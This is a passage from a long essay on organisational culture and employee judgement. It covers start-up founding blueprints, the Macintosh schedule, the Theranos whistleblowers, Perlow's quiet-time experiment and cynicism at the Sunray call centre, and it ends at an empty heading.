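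Those who left were probably the long-serving staff. For each dimension that had changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share who had arrived in the past six months was 5.1 points higher, even after allowing for recent turnover. Baron and colleagues call this "old guard disenchantment". Weaker evidence suggests that the departures were worst where the founding chief executive stayed on and personally made the change. Employees may find a change of ideas harder to forgive when it comes from the person who recruited them with the old ones than when it comes from a newcomer.

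Growth gives managers a reason to change. Hannan told Rigoglioso that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company gets larger, but that moving to them from a star or commitment blueprint "proves to be dangerous". The firms still drifted toward bureaucracy. Only 8 of the 156 founders had started with a bureaucratic blueprint, but 26 of the current chief executives had one.

None of those 26 firms, however, had begun with a commitment blueprint. Twelve had begun with an engineering blueprint, which suits formal procedures fairly well, and one had been a star firm. Four of the eleven commitment firms changed to mixed blueprints, and none of the four failed. The study therefore includes no commitment firm that became a bureaucracy, the change most relevant to a mission-driven company. Baron and colleagues suggest that managers may have avoided this change because they foresaw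 the trouble it would cause. The best direct evidence of such trouble is that five firms that gave up a commitment or star blueprint for a mixed one had clearly higher turnover than firms that kept theirs.

### Memory, boom years and missing failures

The data on the original blueprints come entirely from founders' recollections. The typical firm was six years old when the researchers first visited, and the founder of a company that had remained friendly and done well may have wrongly remembered planning it that way. Baron and colleagues could partly check for this. The blueprint a founder remembered predicted how heavily the firm now relied on managers and administrators, but the current chief executive's blueprint did not. If founders had been describing the firm as it was now, the chief executive's blueprint should have been the better predictor. Some founders also admitted that their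 first ideas had been naive. The check does not rule out that founders remembered everyone as having cared more than they did.

The boom of the late 1990s may also have exaggerated some results. Investors were listing companies that they would have turned away in harder times, so a listing is weaker evidence of a sound business. Engineers could easily quit and find another job, so a broken promise probably led to more resignations than it would have elsewhere. Hannan and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in the boom and in the bust that began in March 2000, but their study covers only about fifteen months of the bust.

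The sample is missing firms that died early, because a company had to survive long enough to be listed in a business directory or noticed by the local press. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* cites an estimate that only six in every million ideas for a high-tech business become public companies, yet 42 firms in this sample went public within a few years. These were already successful companies, and nobody would have interviewed the founders of any commitment firm that collapsed in its first year.

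The hardest problem is that a firm's troubles can cause both a change of blueprint and its failure. Hannan himself told Rigoglioso that companies often changed how they managed people to cut costs, sometimes under pressure from investors during a financial crunch. A firm in that position might have failed anyway. But Hannan and colleagues measured the changes before the failures, and they found nothing that predicted which firms would change except industry, revenue and age, which they had already allowed for. Investors also valued changed and unchanged firms about equally on the first day of trading, which would be surprising if the changed firms were visibly weaker. This evidence makes it more likely that the change itself did some harm, though probably less than the raw threefold figure implies.

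The project also offers little direct guidance on a company such as Anthropic, which has grown from forty employees to five thousand. The median firm in the turnover data had about forty employees, and the largest had fewer than 1,700.

In *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (2002), Jesper Sørensen compared large, established public companies using ratings of how strong their cultures were, meaning how widely and firmly their people shared the same values. Firms with strong cultures performed more consistently from year to year in stable industries, but this advantage disappeared in volatile ones. Sørensen attributed the difference to how organisations learn. He argued that people who agree on how to do things do them reliably and improve them in small steps, but few try other approaches, so the firm has fewer alternatives when the market shifts.

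That fits Schein's account of DEC, whose culture helped it early and hindered it later. It fits less well with the commitment start-ups, which survived in one of the world's most volatile industries. However, Sørensen measured how steady large firms' results were, and a start-up can survive a few very uneven years. The content of the values may matter too. Employees who agree about how to treat one another can still argue about the technology, but a firm whose shared values include a theory of where the industry is going has much more to lose if the theory is wrong.

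### When staff live under values and rules together

Growing firms usually keep their shared values and add rules, so employees work under both. Gill's framework helps explain why some employees accept this and others fight it. He asks whether workers experience the controls as compatible with who they are, so that complying brings fulfilment rather than suffering. He also asks whether they find the controls coherent, so that the values and the rules require the same behaviour. The two answers give four combinations.

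| | Values and rules coherent | Values and rules at odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers find them fulfilling** | Complementing: commitment, little resistance | Coexisting: cooperation, with some resistance |
| **Workers suffer under them** | Clashing: open challenge | Competing: outward compliance, quiet evasion |

ISE is Gill's example of complementing controls. Its rules spelled out values of fairness that the workers had learned as children, so following the rules was a way of being a decent person.

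At an Australian coke plant with 600 employees, a new manager gave a workforce that had long resented its superiors' privileges a real say in how the plant ran, and most of the workers liked it. Then a worker behaved violently and damaged property. A manager left the team to deal with him over a weekend, then changed his mind and fired the man himself. The workers stopped work for the first time in about eighteen months. Gill counts this as coexisting control and argues persuasively that the strikers were demanding that management honour its own new values.

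Nurses in a British hospital were in a competing situation. Managers brought in targets, audits and customer-satisfaction surveys and told staff to treat patients as consumers. The nurses saw themselves as patients' advocates and thought the idea was rubbish. Because the hospital's values fitted poorly with its rules and it had few means of enforcing the required warmth, the nurses could put on a smile when necessary, mock the policy among themselves and continue to nurse as they thought right.

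Machinists at StitchCo, a British clothing company, had no such freedom. *Accounting for Teamwork* (Mahmoud Ezzamel and Hugh Willmott, 1998) describes how the company moved them into teams and tied each woman's earnings to her team's output. Because the pay system reinforced the company's values, a machinist could not ignore teamwork without losing money. Many objected to policing their workmates and to paying for slower ones, and they resisted openly. The arrangement was close to ISE's on paper, since both made teams of manual workers answerable for one another's output, but the ISE workers had written their own rules and took pride in them.

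The framework is better at classifying cases than predicting them. Gill infers that workers found the controls fulfilling partly from their embrace of them, then uses that fulfilment to explain why they embraced them. The framework also applies to individuals, so one firm may contain all four situations at once. Joey, for example, worked under the same rules as the teammates who dismissed him. Where values and rules reinforce each other and people take pride in both, an absence of protest is as consistent with Barker's tighter cage as with a good job.

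Staff who dislike a new arrangement can also leave. The machinists mostly stayed and argued, but engineers in Silicon Valley in the 1990s could find another job within weeks. When a start-up gave up its founder's blueprint, many of them probably left without much protest. The longest-serving seem to have left first, so the firm lost the people who best remembered what it had promised.

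## Founders and urgency: the Macintosh team, Theranos and a software group

The Stanford researchers recorded founders' intentions and how their firms fared, but they could not learn from their interviews what happens when a founder insists on something that the engineers in the room know to be wrong. Members of Apple's Macintosh team, who worked under Steve Jobs from 1981 to 1984, have described such moments in detail. But they had both a charismatic leader and a launch date that always seemed close, so we cannot tell from their accounts which did more to cloud people's judgement. Researchers have since tested the effect of a charismatic speech on its own, and have observed engineers working in constant crisis under managers nobody revered.

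### A schedule nobody believed

When Andy Hertzfeld joined the Macintosh project in February 1981, the only other software person was his new manager, Bud Tribble. In *Reality Distortion Field*, published by O'Reilly, Hertzfeld recalls that in their first talk about the work, Tribble showed him an official schedule that had the computer shipping in early January 1982, about ten months away. Hertzfeld called it crazy, and Tribble answered, almost in a whisper, that he knew. When Hertzfeld asked why he didn't correct it, Tribble said that Jobs had a "reality distortion field" and would not accept any date but early 1982.

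Tribble took the phrase "reality distortion field" from a *Star Trek* episode in which aliens create their own world by mental force. He meant that Jobs, when present, could convince people of practically anything. The magazine *Skeptic* quotes him as saying that the effect wore off when Jobs left, but made realistic schedules difficult. Hertzfeld's own definition, given in *The Reality Distortion Field* (Shermer, 2012), combined a charismatic way of speaking and a strong will with an "eagerness to bend any fact to fit the purpose at hand". Tribble also thought the field enabled Jobs to change reality, so the phrase was partly a compliment.

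Jobs had not persuaded Tribble, although people often tell this as a story about persuasion. With Jobs out of the room, Tribble knew that the date was wrong and said so to the first colleague who asked. But Jobs had changed the official schedule, so Apple's senior managers were planning around a date that neither of the two people writing the software believed.

Tribble may have had several reasons for leaving the schedule alone. Jobs had already rejected other answers, so a corrected schedule would probably have led to an argument and then to the old date again. A false date posed little risk to Tribble, because the whole team would miss it together. He may also have seen the date as a way to keep up the pace, which it could do even if nobody believed it. Hertzfeld called the schedule crazy but went to work on the project anyway. He later recalled that knowing about the reality distortion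 field did not protect people from it, and that most of the team gave up trying to resist.

Apple (1984) announced the Macintosh in a press release dated 24 January, about two years after the official date. Work scheduled for ten months took nearly three years. Jobs seems to have believed his own dates. According to Apple Matters' *The Mac Misses (Another) Ship Date*, he bet $5,000 that the Macintosh would reach the market before the Lisa, a more expensive computer from another Apple division, and lost in January 1983. The sum was small for a man with a fortune in Apple shares, but he probably wouldn't have bet on a date he knew to be false.

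Apple's original plan was more cautious. Jef Raskin, who created the Macintosh project, had aimed for a release in late 1982. In notes he added in 1993 to his own account, *The Genesis and History of the Macintosh Project*, Raskin recalls that Jobs called this schedule too long and promised to have the hardware out sooner. Management liked the faster schedule. Raskin's estimate was closer, but still more than a year too early. The comparison isn't quite fair to either man because the machine changed. Raskin had imagined something highly portable, and halfway through the project Jobs demoralised the designers by demanding an entirely new look, according to Time's *Apple Launches a Mac Attack*.

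Raskin, who had started the Macintosh project, did object openly. On 19 February 1981, the same month Hertzfeld arrived, he sent Apple's chief executive a memo complaining that Jobs was late, showed bad judgement, interrupted people and didn't listen, according to Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history*. Jobs kept control of the Macintosh, and Raskin left Apple the following year. If Tribble knew about the memo, he had one more reason not to correct the schedule.

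### Why the team stayed devoted

Jobs was often hard to work for. Time reported that he sent irate memos when progress was slow and forbade engineers to show the Macintosh to their friends, but gave the singer Joan Baez a private look. It also described a rivalry with the Lisa division that at times "verged on fratricide". The Macintosh team worked under a pirate flag, looked down on the Lisa and thought the larger division had become as bureaucratic as IBM. This rivalry gave them a reason to work long hours whether or not they liked Jobs.

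Jobs also gave people chances they would not have had elsewhere. Burrell Smith had never attended college and joined Apple as a service technician, but he designed the Macintosh's main circuit board. Hertzfeld recalls in *Steve Wozniak University*, also published by O'Reilly, that in the autumn of 1983 Jobs picked Smith and a few others as the official "Macintosh Design Team" and put them in front of the press. Engineers at large companies seldom received public credit for a product. Some of the team's devotion to Jobs was probably a fair return for the opportunities and recognition he gave them.

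Jobs once told the Macintosh engineers to make the computer start up faster because this would save lives. He reasoned that if five million people each saved ten seconds a day, the total over a year would come to dozens of lifetimes. (It comes to about 580 years, or some eight lifetimes.) In a passage that MacTrast reprints, Hertzfeld says that the team found the pitch funny and did cut more than ten seconds from the start-up time. But he doubted that the speech had much effect, because they had wanted to make the software fast anyway.

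The other story took place during an interview with the magazine *Byte* in October 1983. A reporter asked how many man-years had gone into QuickDraw, the graphics software that Bill Atkinson had written alone. Jobs turned to Atkinson, who said he had worked on it on and off for four years. Jobs then told the reporter that Apple had invested twenty-four man-years in it. Hertzfeld, in *The Mythical Man Year*, jokes that one Atkinson year must have equalled six ordinary ones, and that even this may have been too modest. He does not mention anyone correcting the figure. The exaggeration did no harm, but several people who knew the true number heard their leader give the press a false one, and they remembered it with affection.

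The team also joked about the hours. Members had sweatshirts boasting of working 90 hours a week and loving it. RR Auction, which offered one for sale, quotes the Apple designer Jerry Manock, who remembered Smith taping over the 9 at a staff party so that his read "0 HRS/WK". Everyone laughed, but Manock thought Smith was rapidly burning out. Kunda saw the same role distancing at Tech, where jokes were also weak warnings.

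Hertzfeld published these stories about twenty years after the events, so the dialogue is a reconstruction, though other documents confirm the dates. He was also looking back on a famous success, and someone who had worked the same hours on a computer that sold badly might remember the whisper and the sweatshirt differently.

### What a speech can do by itself

No second Macintosh team did the same work without Jobs, so nobody can say how much effort he added. Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2022), in *Just Words?*, avoided this problem by hiring an actor to give a speech to workers. In November 2013, the Birmingham Children's Hospital needed about 30,000 fundraising letters put into envelopes. The researchers recruited 120 temporary workers through an employment agency, and 106 turned up. The workers came in small groups to learn the task, heard the five-minute speech about the campaign,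 and took the materials home for three hours of paid work. They didn't know they were in a study.

The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of three conditions. In two, the actor gave a plain but competent speech. In the third, his speech had much the same content and length but more metaphors, stories, contrasts and rhetorical questions, and he used livelier gestures. Trained coders counted 44 such verbal devices in its 48 sentences, compared with 16 in the 41 sentences of the plain version. Every worker earned a flat £28.40, and those in one of the plain-speech conditions could also earn 12 pence for each envelope beyond the first 220.

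| Speech | Pay | Envelopes per worker | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Flat | 231 | Baseline |
| Plain | Flat, plus a piece rate | 278 | 20% more |
| Charismatic | Flat | 271 | 17% more |

The charismatic speech raised output about as much as the bonus did, without adding to the wage bill, and spot checks showed no loss of quality. The statistical evidence for the increase in output is fairly weak. It is significant at the usual level if each worker is treated as independent, but just misses that level if the calculation allows for workers in the same session influencing one another.

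Meslec, Curseu and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance*, tried to repeat the result with speeches on video. In their first attempt, with 118 people, bonuses raised output but charisma did not. They then recruited 274 people and made sure the workers shared a culture with the people the charity would help, and this time charisma did raise output. The two studies differed in both size and setting, so the cultural match may not explain the different results.

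Antonakis and colleagues also ran three laboratory experiments, with students in Lausanne. Groups of four played ten rounds of a game in which each player received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool benefited the whole group, but a selfish player did best by contributing nothing. Before the first round the students watched a video of an actor urging them to contribute.

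| Set-up | Average contribution, plain speech | Average contribution, charismatic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Students watch alone | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Watch alone; contributions also raise money for a children's hospital | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Same, but students watch together in silence | 13.6 | 16.1 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. It was small in the first round and tended to grow, because people who had watched the charismatic speech together were slower to cut their contributions. The researchers suspect that watching together made people feel like a group, since the speech had not clearly changed how much they initially expected others to contribute. But the researchers did not measure group identity, and the evidence that watching together matters is only marginal. If they are right, addressing all the staff in one room gives a founder something that a recording watched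 at a desk would not.

None of this shows that the workers came to believe anything new. Nobody asked those in Birmingham what they thought of the campaign. The researchers had about 300 other people rate recordings of the two speeches. They found the second speech more charismatic, but it did not make the task seem more meaningful to them or arouse different emotions. People may therefore work harder after a stirring speech without changing their view of what the work is worth.

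The workers also had no doubts for a speech to overcome, because hardly anyone disputes that children in hospital should have a good Christmas. More effort on this task meant more envelopes, whereas an engineer who works harder on the wrong design may do more damage than a lazy one. The experiment offers no evidence that a charismatic speaker can get people to accept a false schedule or a faulty product. Nor does it test devotion to a founder, or charisma in Weber's sense, because the speaker was a stranger the workers heard for five minutes.

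### Theranos and the founders who fail

Most of what people know about charismatic founders comes from those who succeeded. If a hundred founders each demanded something their engineers considered impossible and five got it, journalists and biographers would write about those five. Readers would conclude that refusing to take no for an answer leads to great products, even though the other ninety-five refused just as firmly. Studying only the winners cannot show whether the refusal helped, did nothing or made failure more likely.

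Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. She promised to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, which would make testing cheap and nearly painless. Commentators once compared her to Jobs (Korosec, 2018, *Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes Charged With Massive Fraud By SEC*). The comparison gave some investors a reason to ignore warnings about Holmes, because they had learned from the Macintosh that visionaries overrule cautious engineers.

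In March 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Elizabeth Holmes, Theranos and its former president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, with fraud. The SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani* (2018) describes a years-long scheme that raised more than $700 million through false or exaggerated statements about the company's technology, business and finances. The SEC alleged that Theranos's own analyser could perform only a small number of tests, and that the company ran most patients' samples on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes gave up control of the company to settle the case. She and Theranos neither admitted nor denied the allegations (SEC, 2018). In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors and acquitted her of the charges concerning patients.

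The law blog post *SEC Disrupts the Disrupters*, from SEC Actions, rejects the idea that Theranos was a bold venture that overreached, and calls hype and groundless statements an age-old strategy of fraud. That fairly describes what investors heard, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of employees, most of whom had no part in any fraud, kept working there.

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz both joined Theranos in 2013, soon after leaving university, and both have said that Holmes's vision attracted them. In their jobs they saw the company's devices often fail quality-control checks, in which a laboratory tests samples whose correct values it already knows. They also saw colleagues discard outlying results until the remainder looked acceptable. In April 2014 Shultz emailed his concerns to Holmes. Balwani replied, scorning his grasp of the subject, and Shultz resigned. Cheung took her own concerns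 to Balwani and left the same month. Shultz's grandfather George, a former secretary of state who sat on the company's board, sided with Holmes.

The mission probably delayed some people's doubts, because staff who expected the device to save lives had a reason to see each failed check as a temporary problem. But the mission also gave Cheung and Shultz grounds for objecting, since a wrong blood test can harm the patients the company said it wanted to help. Both reached their conclusion and told senior people within months, while they were still employees. Their belief in the company's purpose may be why they cared enough to complain.

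Secrecy affected who had grounds to doubt the device. Theranos discouraged its departments from sharing information, so an employee in marketing could sincerely believe in the device without having seen a failed check. The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, had access to the results, and he too objected and left in 2014. The best-known doubters at the trials were people who had seen the data. This suggests that access to it contributed to their doubts, although prosecutors chose witnesses who had objected, and other laboratory staff saw some of the same problems and stayed.

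The legal threats came later, in 2015, when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter was investigating the company. Its lawyers confronted Shultz at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign a statement. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Cheung received a letter threatening to sue her. She then wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, and its inspectors found problems serious enough to put patients in immediate jeopardy. Since the threats followed the resignations, they cannot explain why colleagues kept quiet in 2013 and 2014. The confidentiality agreements that staff signed on joining may explain some of that silence. The threats mainly affected what outsiders could find out.

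Jobs and Holmes may have looked much alike to an employee in the first year, since both insisted on something the technical staff could not yet deliver. Apple postponed the launch several times until the Macintosh worked, whereas Theranos began testing patients before its product was ready. Jobs's promises also concerned the future, so anyone could check them once the date had passed. Holmes made claims about what her technology could already do, which very few people outside the laboratory could check.

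Theranos is a single, unusual failure. Most start-ups that fail run out of money without deceiving anybody, and people forget their founders' speeches. A proper test would follow many founders from the start, recording how each responded to engineers who said no and which companies survived.

### Emergency without a charismatic founder

Staff can keep quiet about an impossible deadline even without a founder to be devoted to. For *The Time Famine*, Perlow (1999) spent nine months with a software group at an American corporation she called Ditto. The group had 17 members, including its manager, and belonged to a team of 45 developing a colour laser printer. Ditto usually took three to five years to develop a product but had allowed nine months for this one. The division was losing money, and one manager told her that it would fold if the printer failed. The engineers therefore worked under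 an urgency narrative that was largely true. Such an account of events makes delay seem dangerous and speed a duty, as talk of an AI race does today.

Perlow was on site about four days a week. She shadowed each member of the group for at least half a day, and on randomly chosen days she asked engineers to wear a watch that beeped every hour and to write down everything they had done since the last beep. Their first 35 logs showed that they spent nearly 60% of their time working alone and just over 30% with other people. The time alone was fragmented, with three-quarters of the uninterrupted stretches lasting an hour or less.

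One engineer, whom Perlow calls Andy, arrived at 8 a.m. on a Wednesday in November. Colleagues needed him for a faulty network card, some test patterns and a manager's update. Until 4:50 p.m. he never worked alone for more than 25 minutes at a time. He then worked undisturbed until 8:15 p.m., ran into trouble with someone else's code and went home. The engineers judged 96% of such interactions helpful to somebody but only 10% urgent, and 95% were unplanned.

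Perlow traced the interruptions to a loop in which everybody was so busy with the latest emergency that nobody had time to prevent the next one. For example, an engineer starts the day with a task that she expects to finish by noon. Two colleagues tell her that a senior manager wants a demonstration on Monday, so she drops the task and goes to find a third colleague, who loses the morning too. Her own task slips to the following week and becomes urgent, so she has to rush it and interrupts whoever can help.

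The managers' attention followed the same pattern. One engineer had to use an unfamiliar program and asked in September for access to its telephone help line, which cost $5,000. Her managers refused. She kept asking as she fell further behind, and they agreed in December, when her situation was desperate. By then she had spent four months working out most of the answers herself.

Rewards reinforced the long hours. In a confidential meeting at the end of the year, managers ranked all the software engineers in the division and wrote a comment on each. The comments on the top ten all mentioned long hours, 80 to 100 a week for the top two. One woman had been getting up early to work at her kitchen table, but after her manager was impressed to find her at the office at two in the morning, she made a point of doing such work there. Helping others counted for little. The group's highest-ranked engineer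 was known among his peers for making people feel stupid when they asked him questions. Another engineer, the only one with experience of the new technology, told his manager that requests for help were swamping his own work, and was told he could help others in his own time.

An engineer in such a workplace needs a crisis to become a hero. Crises will arise even if nobody creates them deliberately, as long as managers notice the person who saves a project at midnight and overlook the one whose work never needed saving.

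Engineers at Ditto also kept their doubts from their managers. One evening a manager telephoned an engineer at home because he wanted to announce at an 8.30 meeting the next morning that the software was ready. The engineer knew that this "would have taken a miracle", but he said nothing, came in at seven and did his best. The software worked at about half past eleven. Another engineer described the general rule: "I never disagree, although sometimes I complain later on." The engineers went along because they thought that managers judged them on their willingness, not because a leader had charmed them, and the rankings suggest that they were right about how they were judged.

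The effect on judgement was much the same as at Apple. The manager went into his meeting counting on software that the person responsible for it did not expect to be ready. But the remedy would have to be different, because a founder who distorts schedules might be overruled or replaced, whereas replacing any one manager at Ditto would have left the rewards and interruptions as they were.

### Quiet time

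Perlow and the engineers then tried to break the loop by agreeing on hours when nobody would interrupt anyone else. In the first phase they kept three mornings a week quiet until noon. In the second they set aside 11am to 3pm every day for working together and kept the rest of the day quiet. The third phase repeated the first, and afterwards the engineers carried on by themselves. At each stage all 17 members of the group rated their productivity relative to before the experiment.

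| Stage | Members rating their productivity above average (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Three quiet mornings a week | 10 |
| Shared hours from 11am to 3pm, otherwise quiet | 7 |
| Three quiet mornings a week, again | 11 |
| One month on, run by the engineers | 8 |

Engineers said they finished work during the day that they would otherwise have left until late evening. They also began to think about how their questions disrupted other people's work. One had always worried about getting quiet time for himself and now realised his colleagues needed it too. Managers checked on progress less often. The software manager, who had been among the most sceptical, decided he could set a task and leave people to do it.

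The printer launched on time, which had happened only once before in the division's history. The vice-president in charge said he didn't think they could have met the deadline without quiet time. The date had looked absurd by Ditto's usual standards, so engineers who doubt a schedule can be wrong. But the printer was much cheaper than the machines the team had previously spent years on, and may have been easier to build.

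The vice-president's opinion is the only evidence linking quiet time to the launch. There was no comparison team working without it, and the engineers rated themselves in an experiment they had helped design. People often work better for a while when a researcher takes an interest in them. That can't fully explain the ratings, because Perlow was equally interested during the second phase, when they were lowest, but the gap between the phases amounts to three or four people.

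Later events are better evidence about the loop. When Perlow returned six months after the launch, little was left of quiet time. A year after the launch the next product was behind schedule, and managers had tried and failed to bring quiet time back to speed it up. One engineer told her, "We had no incentive to abide by quiet time", and said that nobody had followed it. Managers still rewarded people for rescuing their own work regardless of the consequences, so anyone who left a colleague undisturbed in the morning took a risk and got no credit for it.

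Two years after the launch, managers were still checking on their engineers less often than before, a change they could sustain on their own. The engineers could not sustain quiet time that way. They understood how the interruptions hurt them, had seen a remedy appear to work and had chosen to continue it, but each of them still had a deadline to meet and needed an answer from somebody at the next desk.

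## Employees who see through the culture: Hephaestus and Sunray

Engineers at Ditto worked towards deadlines they thought hopeless, so managers could learn little about their beliefs from their compliance. Managers who spend heavily on culture hope that employees will do the work unasked because they share its purpose. Researchers have argued since the early 1990s about how often this happens. Some thought that strong cultures were reshaping people's minds, while others replied that employees saw through these cultures. A later view is that seeing through a culture makes little practical difference, because employees who laugh at their company may still work as effectively as those who love it.

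### Three responses at Hephaestus

The sociologist Catherine Casey did fieldwork in a large multinational technology company that she called Hephaestus. Her book, *Work, Self and Society after Industrialism* (1995), is based on the idea that work continues to shape adults' identities through the tasks they do and the language they learn to use about those tasks.

Managers at Hephaestus encouraged staff to think of themselves as a team and a family. This implied obligations beyond the job description, since a relative who insists on the exact terms of an agreement seems cold. Loyalty to the family also competed with an older loyalty to one's occupation. Casey (1996), in *Corporate Transformations*, argued that new technology and flexible working were blurring the boundaries between occupations. An engineer who says that no engineer could approve a design appeals to standards that people outside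 the company helped to set. If she sees herself mainly as one of the team, her objection becomes a disagreement within the family, and she has less outside support for it.

Casey found three responses, which she called collusion, defence and capitulation. Employees who colluded accepted the company's view of who they should be and committed themselves to it. Those who defended themselves resisted inwardly and tried to keep part of their lives out of the company's reach. Those who capitulated had stopped struggling and settled for a practical bargain, doing what managers asked but keeping their reservations. Cynicism helped them stick to the bargain. Casey, quoted in Fleming's *The Labour of Dis-identification* (2006), describes it as a defence against the possibility that "capitulation might collapse into collusion", since collusion was what the company wanted.

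The three responses can look identical to a manager, because all three employees turn up for work. A manager might tell the "family" on a Friday that everyone is pitching in the next day to finish a late order. One employee was planning to come anyway, and on Saturday she feels guilty about leaving at six. A second employee also comes, but he thinks the talk of family is a sham and hides from his colleagues what he had planned to do instead. A third, who argued about weekend work last year and lost, comes for the overtime and makes jokes about happy families.

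A researcher could not tell these people apart from attendance records and has to rely on what they say and how they behave when the manager is away. Casey's categories also leave out an employee who has thought about the company's aims, agrees with them, and would stop agreeing if the facts changed. Such a person would probably count as colluding, a word that implies taking part in something wrong. The categories also describe moments better than they describe people, because the same employee may believe in the culture one day and sneer at it a few days later.

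### Being yourself at Sunray

Sunray was an American-owned call centre in an Australian city, not an engineering firm. About 1,000 people worked there, answering telephones for banks, airlines and insurers. For *‘Being Yourself’ in the Electronic Sweatshop*, Fleming and Sturdy (2010) studied the call centre over eight months and interviewed three human-resources managers and 30 telephone agents and managers. The agents they interviewed were 23 on average. They worked eight-hour shifts on temporary contracts, with two fifteen-minute breaks and a half-hour meal break. Software sent them each call and prompted them on what to say.

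Fleming and Sturdy went to Sunray to study an ordinary corporate culture, with shared values and a revered founder. They found some of this, but also managers telling staff to be themselves. The company used the slogan "Remember the 3Fs: Focus, Fun, Fulfillment" and promised in its training manual that agents would be "free-rangers" rather than battery hens. Managers once asked staff to bring in an object that showed who they were, and one agent brought a surfboard. Teams dressed up as superheroes. A training session in a park involved beer and open flirting, and some agents wore T-shirts with anti-corporate slogans.

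Many staff liked this. Seventeen of the employees interviewed thought the 3Fs motivated people strongly, and one said the company treated her as a whole person, whereas a competitor treated its agents as robots. The company reported that 19% of its staff left each year, compared with 29.5% across the industry. Gay employees could be open about their sexuality, which was a benefit whatever the managers' motives. But the party atmosphere suited some people better than others. One agent said men looked women up and down as they walked past, which made her very uncomfortable.

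In *Just be yourself!*, Fleming and Sturdy (2009) proposed the term "neo-normative control" for this style of management. Employees under the older kind of normative control are supposed to adopt the company's values, whereas those under the newer kind bring their own personalities, tastes and friendships to work, and managers put these to use. A Sunray trainer explained that the more personal a conversation was, the more likely an agent was to persuade the customer. An agent who joked with callers was therefore giving the company a social skill she had learned in her own time and that no script could replace.

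The fun also drew attention away from the job. Agents could choose their clothes and hair colour but not when to have lunch. Fleming and Sturdy call this freedom "around control", because it left the monitoring, scripts and rosters unchanged. One human-resources manager openly said that the company had to "make up for the kind of work that is done here". This isn't necessarily deceptive. Employers also make up for dull work with higher pay, and an agent who knew what the parties were for could still think them a fair exchange.

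An employee who recites company values she doesn't share can tell herself that her real self is elsewhere. Fleming (2013), in *‘Down with Big Brother!’*, points out that she can no longer do this when managers ask for her real self as well. The company also recruited through networks of friends, so an agent who found the parties tiresome might have to say so to people she saw at weekends.

Managers did not welcome every kind of self-expression. An airline agent said that employees had to be "bouncy" and show it. When a woman said she could not attend an away day because she had to look after her children, managers told her that they expected her to go and that she would otherwise have to pay a $65 fee for the end-of-year party. They dismissed another employee who responded to the invitation to express himself by baking cannabis biscuits for his colleagues, though most employers would have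 done the same.

Several agents saw a contradiction in this. One complained that individuality was compulsory, and that being yourself in the way the company wanted was not being yourself. Two others joked gloomily that they and their colleagues were just "plebs". The joke drew attention to the dull work and lack of power that the agents shared, while managers were encouraging them to think about how they differed. People who see that they share a problem are better placed to act on it together.

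A human-resources manager at Sunray told the researchers that no employee there could be this cynical, because the manager would not have hired anyone who thought that way. But one agent who considered the culture "a load of bollocks" had passed the selection interview by saying what the interviewers wanted to hear. Screening for enthusiasm will tend to let in good actors as well as sincere applicants, and managers may then take the acting as proof that the screening worked.

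The evidence on cynicism at Sunray is thinner than the evidence on its parties. Four of the 30 employees were friends whom the researchers met in cafes and also interviewed together at home, in five sessions of about two hours each. Friends complaining about work together are likely to sound more cynical than any of them would alone, just as a training day makes people sound keener. Fleming's 2006 paper on cynicism draws on only four employees. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggested that later research should look at burnout rates and at what happens when people's work and leisure friendships overlap, neither of which the interviews could measure.

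Sunray is also a poor guide to how engineers respond. The staff at Tech had real discretion over interesting work, whereas Sunray talked about freedom but gave its agents almost no discretion. Agents could see that gap from the screens they worked at, so their cynicism is not evidence of how people respond when the freedom is more genuine.

### Willmott's charge and the first replies

Fleming and Sturdy joined a dispute that the management scholar Hugh Willmott had helped start in 1993. His article *Strength Is Ignorance; Slavery Is Freedom* took its title from the slogans in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Its main target was *In Search of Excellence*, the 1982 bestseller by Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, who wrote approvingly of strong-culture companies that "you either buy into their norms or you get out".

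Willmott (2003) restates the argument in *Renewing Strength*. Peters and Waterman sincerely promised employees autonomy in deciding how to serve a customer or improve a product, but managers chose the values those decisions had to serve. Willmott compared this to Orwell's "doublethink", the ability to hold two contradictory beliefs and forget the contradiction when convenient. He contrasted it with what Weber called value-rational action, in which people compare different values and consciously decide which to live by. By that standard, an employee is only partly free if she may choose how to pursue quality but may not ask whether it should come before something else.

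Willmott's objection was moral, so it would stand even if every culture programme failed. It is less convincing when someone joins an organisation because of its values. A doctor who chooses to work for a medical charity has already compared several ways of living, and few people would call the charity totalitarian for expecting her to care about patients. The important question is whether she would later still ask if the charity was doing harm, and be heard if she said it was. Willmott wrote about choice as something that people keep struggling to exercise, so he could accept the example and still worry that she would stop asking after ten years there.

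He offered little evidence about actual employees, and in 1995 the sociologists Paul Thompson and Stephen Ackroyd criticised a whole group of writers for this weakness. *Beyond Power and Resistance* (Fleming and Spicer, 2008) summarises their complaint that some scholars took the mere existence of a vision statement or culture programme as proof that workers had lost the will to oppose it. Thompson and Ackroyd argued that resistance had never gone away, pointing to organised action, humour, sexuality and scepticism. They also doubted that the new management methods worked as well as their critics feared.

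Research on call centres soon supported them. Two earlier writers had compared call centres to a panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and had called supervisors' power there "rendered perfect". But Bain and Taylor (2000), in *Entrapped by the ‘electronic panopticon’?*, found employees resisting in a telecommunications call centre. Fleming and Sewell (2002), in *Looking for the good soldier, švejk*, agreed that scholars had neglected resistance, but thought that anyone who expected strikes would find it hard to see. Their title refers to a soldier in a Czech comic novel who causes havoc by obeying with great enthusiasm. An office worker might do the same by covering his car in company stickers, or by flooding the suggestion box with ideas that are almost useful.

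### Cynics who keep working

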